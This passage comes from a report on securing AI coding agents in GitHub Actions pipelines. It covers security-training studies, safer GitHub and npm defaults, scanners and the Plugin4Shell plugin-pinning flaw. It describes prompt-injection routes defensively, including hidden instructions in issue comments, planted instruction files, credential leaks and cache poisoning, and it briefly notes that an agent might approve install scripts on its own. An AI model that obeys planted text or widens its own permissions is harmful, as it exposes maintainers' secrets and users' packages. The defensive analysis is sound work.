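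Other large trials had similar or worse results. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who didn't. Their smaller study in 2024 found a slight benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for future failures worked just as well as lessons, so the lessons may have worked mainly as reminders. Rozema and Davis (2025) reproduced the disappointing results in another large study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. Their poster *Does Phishing Training Work?* describes a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology company.

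The 1.7 points don't predict how well training on pipelines would work, because clicking on a link is more like approving an agent's command than writing a workflow, and a maintainer who takes a course may have sought it out. The low completion rate is more relevant to a company that makes every developer take a short lesson on agents, since many of them will probably close it before finishing. An attacker also needs only one person to make the mistake at a company with hundreds of repositories, as in the hospital system.

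### Storing passwords without an instruction to do it safely

Writing a workflow is more like a programming task in which security matters but the request doesn't mention it. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a university social network. They told half the students to store users' passwords securely, and told the others that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use.

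A well-designed program adds a salt to each password, a random value that makes identical passwords look different. It then saves the output of a hash function, a one-way calculation that doesn't reveal its input, instead of the password itself. The calculation should be slow, so that someone who steals the database can't test billions of guesses.

All ten students without the instruction saved the passwords in readable form. Of the ten who had it, seven used some kind of hash function, and four met the researchers' standard for secure storage by scoring at least six points out of seven.

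Differences in knowledge don't explain this. One student without the instruction rated their knowledge of password storage seven out of seven and still saved readable passwords. The student with the lowest score for security expertise had received the instruction and wrote one of the four secure solutions, although the registration code didn't work. In a pilot, some students without the instruction knew how to store passwords securely but hadn't thought the task called for it. They finished the task, saw questions about password storage in the follow-up survey, and went back to add secure storage.

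The researchers then doubled the number of students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 students with the instruction tried to store passwords securely, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Those two gave up and submitted insecure versions.

Many of the students said they would have been more careful at a company. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers for a similar task (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*). They excluded one freelancer, who suspected a study, from the results. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers with the instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 without it. Those without it did slightly better than the students had, but the difference could be due to chance.

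These counts include any hash function, even an outdated one. By the standard of the student study, only five freelancers with the instruction and two without it stored the passwords securely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight of the 43 freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, in their first or final version. The instruction made many more people try to protect the passwords, but they also needed to know how. Training can teach them, and a reminder can prompt them to use what they learned.

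The researchers, still posing as the client, asked 18 freelancers to replace their insecure versions, and 12 then hashed the passwords. One added an outdated hash function in ten minutes and called the job easy. Paying 200 euros instead of 100 had no significant effect, but the groups were too small to detect anything except a large effect.

Developers' accounts of their own security habits are unreliable. Thirty freelancers said they stored passwords securely even when not told to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also finds that developers who store passwords insecurely think they are following best practice.

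A maintainer adding "an agent that labels new issues" is in much the same position as the freelancers who weren't given the instruction, because the task describes a function but not who may start the agent or what it can access. A maintainer who has passed an exam on prompt injection may still not think of it while doing this task. The survey of 203 developers also gives little reason to expect that knowing about incidents will be enough.

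Storing passwords securely is easier than securing an agent workflow in one respect, because good solutions are widely available. Every student who stored passwords securely had copied the code. A maintainer who copies a workflow may copy a flaw with it, as happened with the examples from Google and GitHub. A reminder about agents in pipelines therefore has to list what to check, and preferably link to a safe example.

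### Reminders for developers and for agents

A reminder can also come from the tool a developer is using. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, in which a programming library gave some of them a warning and advice when their code was insecure. Of those who received the warning, 73% improved their code. It appeared while they were still working on the task, so they didn't have to remember a lesson from months before.

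In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to write part of a web application and reminded them all to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, and the others used the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while Gemini made no significant difference. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. It gives no reason to think an AI assistant can replace experience once a developer has thought to mention security.

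Developers can also give the reminder to the agent. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), researchers had two coding agents produce 400 web applications. Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt reduced reported security findings by about a third for both agents. The paragraph costs almost nothing, and a team can put it in a template so nobody has to remember to add it.

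This may help when an agent writes the workflow file, but the experiment tested web applications, and about two-thirds of the findings remained. The developer also has to decide what to put in the paragraph, because an instruction to "write secure code" doesn't include the fact that the nightly publishing token can also release production versions.

### Bonus marks for fewer warnings

Developers may also neglect security because they gain nothing from it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested a reward in a software engineering course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria in the summer term of 2025. The 84 students worked in 14 teams, each of which wrote a multiplayer game for Android phones in three stages. Students could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of 200 ordinary ones, enough to improve their final mark by a full grade.

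In six teams, with 32 students, the bonus depended on general code quality. In the other eight, with 52 students, it depended on reducing the number of warnings that three automatic scanners gave per line of code. All the teams received both kinds of report, so the researchers could study the reward separately from the information. The teams with the security bonus had a median of 5 warnings per 100 lines, compared with 8 in the other teams (p = 0.034).

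The result is promising, but it was no longer statistically significant after Rass and colleagues accounted for project stage and whether the code ran on the phone or the server. The researchers also assigned the bonuses to four whole course sections instead of to individual teams. Only one of the four instructors taught under both conditions, so differences in teaching could have produced some of the gap.

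The timing raises another doubt. The gap was already present in the first stage, when no team could earn a bonus, and it didn't grow significantly afterwards. Students had heard about the bonus by then and may have started more carefully because of it. But the formula rewarded improvement on the first stage, so a clean start earned nothing. (The students hadn't seen the exact formula.)

Rass and colleagues cite the average change in the server code as further support for the reward, with a ratio of 4.9 for the security teams and 2.7 for the others. Under their formula, however, a ratio above 1 means that warnings became more frequent. Unless the published figures invert the formula, they are evidence against the reward, though the difference wasn't significant either way.

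It's also uncertain how much the warnings had to do with security. One of the scanners, Detekt, mainly checks code quality in Kotlin, the language all the teams used for their phone apps. In two Kotlin projects from an earlier trial run, Detekt produced 136 of the 168 warnings. The researchers deliberately counted quality problems because these can become security problems later, but a drop in warnings doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker has fewer ways to get in.

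A company could reward its teams in the same way for removing scanner warnings from workflow files. Teams would then have a reason to fix whatever the scanner detects, but they might ignore problems it misses, such as a shared cache. They could also clear every warning by deleting the agent. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who don't receive bonuses. Ho and colleagues report that recent work suggests rewards don't make phishing training more effective.

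### What happens after the training

The next table compares what these studies measured. It also includes a study of code-analysis tools that tested whether people kept any skill once they no longer had help.

| Study | What people received | What the researchers measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing lessons | A short lesson after a click | Clicks on later imitation emails | In the following months |
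| Password storage | An instruction to be secure | How the program stored passwords | During the same task |
| Bonus marks | A reward for fewer warnings | Scanner warnings per line of code | During the same course |
| Code-analysis tools | Help finding flaws | Code written without the help | In a later test |

The last row describes an experiment from *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024). Junior developers, at least some of them university students, used a tool to find and repair flaws, then wrote code without it. Those whose tool pointed to the underlying cause of each flaw improved more than those who used other tools, by 17% according to the abstract and 9% according to the introduction. Testing people without the tool is a good way to separate learning from assistance, but it still measures what they can do in a test rather than what they do in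 everyday work.

Evidence from workplaces is less direct. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Kweon and colleagues of 7,089 Korean organisations, which found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that put more into training probably put more into other protection too, so the training itself may explain little of the difference.

None of these studies counted the flaws in code that developers wrote at work after training. Field studies of secure-coding training that did so may exist, and they would be better evidence for this subject than clicks on emails or warnings in student games.

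### A trial for agents in pipelines

A suitable trial would examine the workflow files that maintainers write for their own projects, months after the training. Researchers could recruit projects that plan to add an agent, then randomly assign each project to a group. They would have to assign whole projects, because maintainers who share a repository also share files and advice.

Three groups would be enough for a trial. The first would receive nothing until the trial ended. The second would receive a short reminder to check the agent's triggers, input, tools and credentials, and the third would take a course with practice in repairing a workflow. The reminder group matters because warning emails worked as well as lessons in one of the phishing trials. If the reminder worked as well as the course, projects could use it instead and save their maintainers several hours.

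After three, six and twelve months, reviewers who didn't know which group a project was in would record the following from its files.

| Part of the workflow | What to record |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether an outsider can start the agent, and whether the job then has access to secrets |
| Tools | Whether the agent has a shell or another tool that its task doesn't need |
| Credentials | The job's secrets and token permissions, and any cache it shares with a release job |
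| Output | Whether a later step runs the agent's answer as a command |
| Function | Whether the agent still does the work the project wanted |

The reviewers should include workflows that maintainers added or changed after the training, because that is when the lesson is hardest to remember. Quiz scores fell quickly after other security training, so the six-month result would be more informative than one from the following week.

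For public projects, researchers can read the files without contacting anyone. This avoids using a security questionnaire, which can itself act as a reminder, as it did in the password pilot. But the files don't show every permission, because the repository's settings can determine what the automatic token may do, and only the package registry shows what a publishing token can release. After the last reading, the researchers could ask maintainers for these details and test a temporary copy of the workflow with a harmless planted instruction.

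The analysis should count every project in its assigned group, even if its maintainers never opened the course. Maintainers who complete a voluntary course are probably more careful anyway, so comparing only those who finish would repeat the problem with the interactive phishing lessons.

The number of projects a trial needs depends on how common the mistake is. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* judged 3.7% of the AI workflows it scanned to be exploitable. If training halved that rate, a trial would need about 1,200 projects per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer for a more common weakness. For example, if 30% of projects by untrained developers gave the agent a tool it didn't need, and training reduced this to 15%, about 120 projects per group would be enough.

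Researchers who find an exploitable workflow during the trial would have to record the flaw and then report it privately to the project, whichever group the project was in. The report would act as a reminder and could make the groups more alike at later measurements, so the main comparison should be how many projects in each group introduced a flaw before anyone warned them.

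## Safer defaults and automatic checks

A safe default protects a project even if its maintainers were never trained or have forgotten their training. GitHub spent years teaching developers to use the pull_request_target trigger safely before it began blocking dangerous uses, according to Le Monde Informatique's *GitHub Actions bloque enfin les attaques ciblant les pull request*. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of the changes GitHub made to npm and Actions between March and July 2026 alter defaults instead of adding options.

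Developers still need training because they can switch a default off and have to know when that is safe. They also need it because most of the new defaults guard against hostile code, but an agent can do harm after merely reading hostile text.

### Install scripts and waiting periods

Besides blocking install scripts, npm 12 blocks dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or another web address. GitHub says a Git dependency could sometimes run code even when the user had turned install scripts off. The package in Khan's test of Cline's workflow came from such an address, so both restrictions should block it.

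The advice to turn off install scripts is much older than npm's default. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, turned them off by default in January 2025, 18 months before npm did, according to Robert, a blogger who checked the release dates in npm's registry. In June 2026, three weeks before npm changed its default, attackers used install scripts to spread malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents.

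Since April 2026, pnpm has also blocked any package version less than 24 hours old. GitHub reports that Dependabot, its service for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days unless the update fixes a security flaw. The malicious Nx versions were available for about four hours and the unauthorised Cline release for about eight, so a 24-hour wait would have covered both. The delay helps only if someone examines new versions in the meantime, which security companies routinely do.

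npm also plans to limit what a thief can do with a publishing token. Some tokens let an automated job publish without two-factor authentication, which is a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. From around January 2027, GitHub expects to stop these tokens from publishing directly. They will still be able to upload a version, but a person will have to approve it before it becomes public. An attacker who had only a token of this kind could then no longer release a package alone, as someone did with Cline's.

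### Who can start a job

By default, only people with write access can start Anthropic's component for running Claude or OpenAI's component for running Codex. Daelman adds that Codex has a second safeguard, which removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. A developer would have to loosen both safeguards to make a Codex workflow vulnerable in the way Daelman describes, whereas Cline's maintainers made their Claude workflow vulnerable by writing one line.

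GitHub is also restricting pull_request_target. *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the trigger is safe if the job uses only the project's own code. It becomes dangerous when developers fetch and run an outsider's version of the code, often because their tests need a secret, such as a password for a private package registry.

In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard step for fetching code so that it no longer fetches an outsider's version under this trigger by default. From 2 December, a month later than first planned, GitHub will block the trigger altogether in public repositories unless their maintainers explicitly allow it, according to its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Until then, the rule runs in a trial mode that records which jobs it would have stopped. The rule doesn't affect private repositories or replace one that a project has already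 set.

Maintainers can also set their own rules for which people and triggers can start workflows, using a preview feature that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. A rule allowing only named maintainers to start the publishing workflow might have stopped the Nx attacker, who started it with another job's automatic token. But a project has to create this rule itself, because by default anyone with write access can start workflows, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

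### What the job can reach

A read-only automatic token would have stopped the Nx attacker from starting the publishing workflow. GitHub made read-only the default in February 2023, but BoostSecurity's *Default permissions used on risky events* warns that new repositories can still inherit the old read-write default from organisations created before then. A maintainer can avoid the uncertainty by declaring the token's permissions in the workflow file.

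The read-only cache that GitHub introduced in June 2026 covers existing repositories, so it protects maintainers who have never heard of cache poisoning. A workflow can opt out by asking for write access, but GitHub warns that this brings back the risk of poisoning.

The next table compares the main defaults with the two incidents. It assumes each default was in force and nobody had changed it, except where noted.

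| Default | Attack on Cline | Attack on Nx |
|---|---|---|
| npm blocks install scripts | Stops the planted package, unless the attacker gets the agent to allow it | Stops the script that stole users' credentials |
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Would have stopped it, but Cline had switched this off | No effect, because the attacker broke in without an agent |
| Public repositories block pull_request_target | No effect, because the attack began with an issue | Stops the title-checking job |
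| The standard step won't fetch an outsider's code | No effect | No effect, because the commands were in the title |
| The automatic token is read-only | No effect, because the attacker used the cache | Stops the attacker from starting the publishing workflow |
| Jobs that outsiders can start can't write to the shared cache | Closes the route to the release job | No effect |

The block on pull_request_target would not have protected Cline, because an agent that sorts issues doesn't use that trigger. A developer who hears that GitHub has "fixed" dangerous triggers could easily miss this.

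GitHub also now takes pull_request_target workflows only from the default branch. Under that rule, removing the vulnerable workflow file from the main branch, as the Nx team had done, would have been enough, even though the file remained in older branches.

### Text the agent reads and answers it gives

Restrictions on code don't protect an agent from hidden instructions in an issue. A fixed script can delete HTML comments before the agent starts, and no model in Nakibly and Babo's replay followed the hidden instructions once the researchers had deleted the comments. The agent must receive only the cleaned text, because a tool that fetches the original issue would bring the comments back. GitHub's list of changes up to July 2026 doesn't include this measure, so maintainers shouldn't assume it is already in place.

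Instruction files need separate treatment. *GitInject* found that a planted one can distort an AI review even in a job that has no secrets. Removing such files before the agent starts also removes any legitimate guidance in them.

A pipeline can also limit what happens to the agent's output. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which use coding agents for tasks such as sorting issues and analysing failed tests, entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to a copy of GitHub's changelog in RSS Parrot's *actions Archives*. The agent proposes an output, and a separate job with limited rights applies it. The first version of the date library's labelling workflow works the same way.

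The second job has to check every part of the proposal. Google's sample workflow checked the labels Gemini chose but not the issue number, so a stranger could have changed the labels on someone else's issue. Free text is harder to check than a label because a comment can have the right format and still contain a malicious link. The design therefore works best when the agent chooses from a short list.

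### GitHub's plan for Actions

GitHub (2026) published a security plan for Actions in March, with target dates for most of its parts. The table compares the targets for a first release with what had appeared by July, or by October for locked dependencies.

| Planned change | Target, counted from March 2026 | State |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what can start workflows | Public preview in 3–6 months | Public preview in June |
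| Locked versions of the components a workflow uses | Public preview in 3–6 months | Public preview by 19 October |
| Secrets limited to particular workflows or branches | Public preview in 3–6 months | Not on GitHub's July list |
| Continuous records of what workflows do | Public preview in 3–6 months | Not on GitHub's July list |
| A firewall for outgoing traffic | Public preview in 6–9 months | Technical preview that only records traffic |

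The date for locked versions comes from a newsletter by Griffiths, who works for GitHub. GitHub may have released some of the other items since July, and its target period for the firewall runs until late December.

Limiting secrets to particular workflows would address the mistake at Nx more directly than the one at Cline. GitHub says a modified workflow wouldn't receive the secret, and the Nx attacker used an altered version of the publishing workflow. At Cline, the altered files would have run inside the genuine nightly release job, which needed the publishing tokens. Maintainers would still need a clean cache and a token that couldn't publish production versions.

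GitHub also plans to stop automatically letting people with write access manage secrets. This follows the principle of least privilege, since someone who fixes bugs in the date library doesn't need to replace its publishing token.

The firewall will run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't turn it off. Maintainers will be able to record where a workflow connects, build a list of permitted addresses and block the rest. This would stop an agent from sending a token to an unknown server. But a job that posts comments needs access to GitHub, and the agents in Guan's attacks leaked credentials through GitHub itself.

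### Checks at the moment of writing

A scanner can show developers why a line is dangerous while they are still looking at it. Aikido has published free rules for Opengrep, an open-source code checker, that look for the flaws described in its PromptPwnd disclosure. Developers can run them on a workflow file in Opengrep's online playground. Aikido also sells an editor extension that checks workflows as developers write them.

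The warning should lead to a specific change. Daelman recommends restricting the agent's tools, keeping untrusted text out of prompts where possible, checking the agent's output before using it, and limiting the internet addresses from which a stolen token works. A maintainer who reads this advice beside their own file doesn't have to remember it from a course six months earlier.

BoostSecurity's scanner, poutine, has a default-permissions rule that flags jobs that start on risky triggers without declaring what their token may do. The Nx team needed this warning when they added their title-checking workflow.

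Neither Daelman's article nor poutine's page gives a detection rate. The academic scanner that traced strangers' text through AI workflows was correct in 96% of its warnings, by its creators' assessment. That suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many vulnerable workflows the scanner missed.

The Hacker News reports another scan, in which a penetration-testing company examined about 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 that were fully exploitable. This is evidence that scanning finds serious problems in important projects, but the number of flaws it missed is again unknown.

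GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) recommends CodeQL, which can find vulnerabilities in workflow files and is free for public repositories. But a scanner helps only if maintainers turn it on and believe its warnings. Depi's customers dismissed a correct warning about Codex because they trusted OpenAI.

A project can also test its agent with planted instructions before deploying it, but the test needs to run in a real pipeline. *GitInject* compared live GitHub runs with three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked on GitHub. One simulator, AgentDojo, predicted four of the 14 and gave eight false alarms. The other two predicted none of the 14.

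Those two nevertheless matched the GitHub results more often than AgentDojo did, in 80% of cases compared with 74%, because most attacks failed and they predicted that every attack would. A buyer comparing scanners by overall accuracy could similarly favor one that misses every successful attack. The simulators were not designed for pipelines, where the results depended on details such as a token left in a file on the runner.

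### Do defaults change more than advice does?

The best available comparison is between two components for running AI in workflows. Anthropic's component blocks strangers by default, and the academic scan confirmed flaws in 13 of the 5,212 workflows that used it (about one in 400). GitHub's text-only component has no such limit, and the scan confirmed flaws in 393 of 795 workflows (almost half). When developers had to add their own check, only 6% of the workflows where a stranger's text could reach something sensitive had an effective one.

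The difference is large enough to matter, but the default can't explain all of it, because people use the two components for different jobs and many of the flawed workflows had copied the same faulty template.

Voluntary precautions worked better in a wave of attacks on `pull_request_target` in spring 2026. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) reports that six accounts sent more than 500 malicious pull requests, at least 475 of them within 26 hours. Targets ranged from hobby projects to Red Hat and Amazon repositories. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most of the projects had taken precautions before GitHub changed its defaults.

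This is encouraging for teaching, since GitHub had warned about that trigger for years. The warnings' contribution is hard to judge, because some attacks may have been poorly designed and some projects may have had experienced security staff. Even a success rate just under 10% could mean almost 50 successful attacks. An attacker who automates the work can tolerate hundreds of failures, so plenty of targets remain even if most maintainers voluntarily adopt safeguards.

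A new default takes effect sooner if it also reaches existing projects. The read-only token default didn't reach them, and an attacker exploited the old setting at Nx two and a half years later. By contrast, GitHub added the safer fetching step's protection to every supported major version on 20 July 2026, as Main Branch, Griffiths's newsletter, explains. Workflows that followed a moving version label received it automatically, but those pinned to an exact version didn't, so some maintainers who had followed the advice on pinning had to update by hand.

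GitHub's summary of its changes doesn't include how many projects are safer as a result. GitHub could use the December block to measure this, and publish how many public repositories used the trigger before the announcement, how many switched to a safer one during the trial period, and how many explicitly allowed it afterwards. Readers would then know how many projects acted on a warning and how many chose to keep the risk.

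### Exceptions require judgement

Developers can turn off each of these protections, and some projects have good reasons to do so. For example, a project may need to produce a test report on an outsider's code using a private package registry. To fetch that code under pull_request_target, the developer must now set allow-unsafe-pr-checkout, which GitHub named so that reviewers and scanners would notice it. The setting that lets everyone use Anthropic's component is called allowed_non_write_users, a name that makes the danger much less obvious.

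npm makes exceptions easy too. npm documents a command that approves install scripts for one named package and an option that approves them for all packages. A developer with a broken build and a deadline may choose the second. The approvals are in package.json, so a reviewer can see them, but only if the reviewer knows why the list matters. An agent with a shell could also run the command while trying to repair the build.

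Even when nobody switches it off, the fetching step's protection doesn't cover code that a script downloads by other means, code from an unrelated repository, or jobs triggered by a comment (GitHub, 2026). Developers who understand the danger will recognise it in these cases, but those who have only learned to obey the error message may look for a way around the error.

GitHub advises developers to ensure that a privileged job only inspects an outsider's code as data and never executes it. That is a sound test for an ordinary script, but anyone deciding on an exception for an agent also needs to check which files the agent loads as instructions.

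Some checks leave the decision to a person. According to TechRepublic, GitHub holds suspicious workflow runs until someone responsible for the repository approves them. This is useful if such runs are rare, but people pay less attention when they see many approval requests. The approver also needs to know what to look for in a pull request that contains instructions for an agent.

In November 2026, shortly before the block on pull_request_target was due, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation were still explaining the underlying problem. They published guidance on several triggers that let strangers start workflows. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes their warning that these workflows may have access to a project's secrets.

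### Plugin4Shell, September 2026

A protection can also fail without anyone switching it off. Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces to add tools or instructions. Marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version of the code, to keep attackers from changing the plugin after its review.

On 17 September 2026, researchers at Air Security disclosed that four widely used agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git, the system that stores the code, can confuse a commit hash with another label of the same name. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to replace the reviewed code with malicious code. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version, and the attack didn't require the user to click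 on anything.

The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, so a stranger who could only open an issue couldn't exploit it. But the main reason to pin a plugin is to protect against its owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account.

The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. GitHub's plan for locked workflow components includes a similar check before a job runs. Pinning is still worth teaching, but a course should explain that a pin protects a project only if the software verifies it. Few developers could have found this flaw by reading their own settings, so the companies that make the agents are mainly responsible.

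By 21 September, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft hadn't yet fixed Copilot, and Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring it. That month, *GitInject* found about 1,600 workflow files that referred to Google's component for running Gemini CLI. Many may not use plugins, but an update won't make the ones that do safe, so their maintainers have to remove the plugins or replace the agent.
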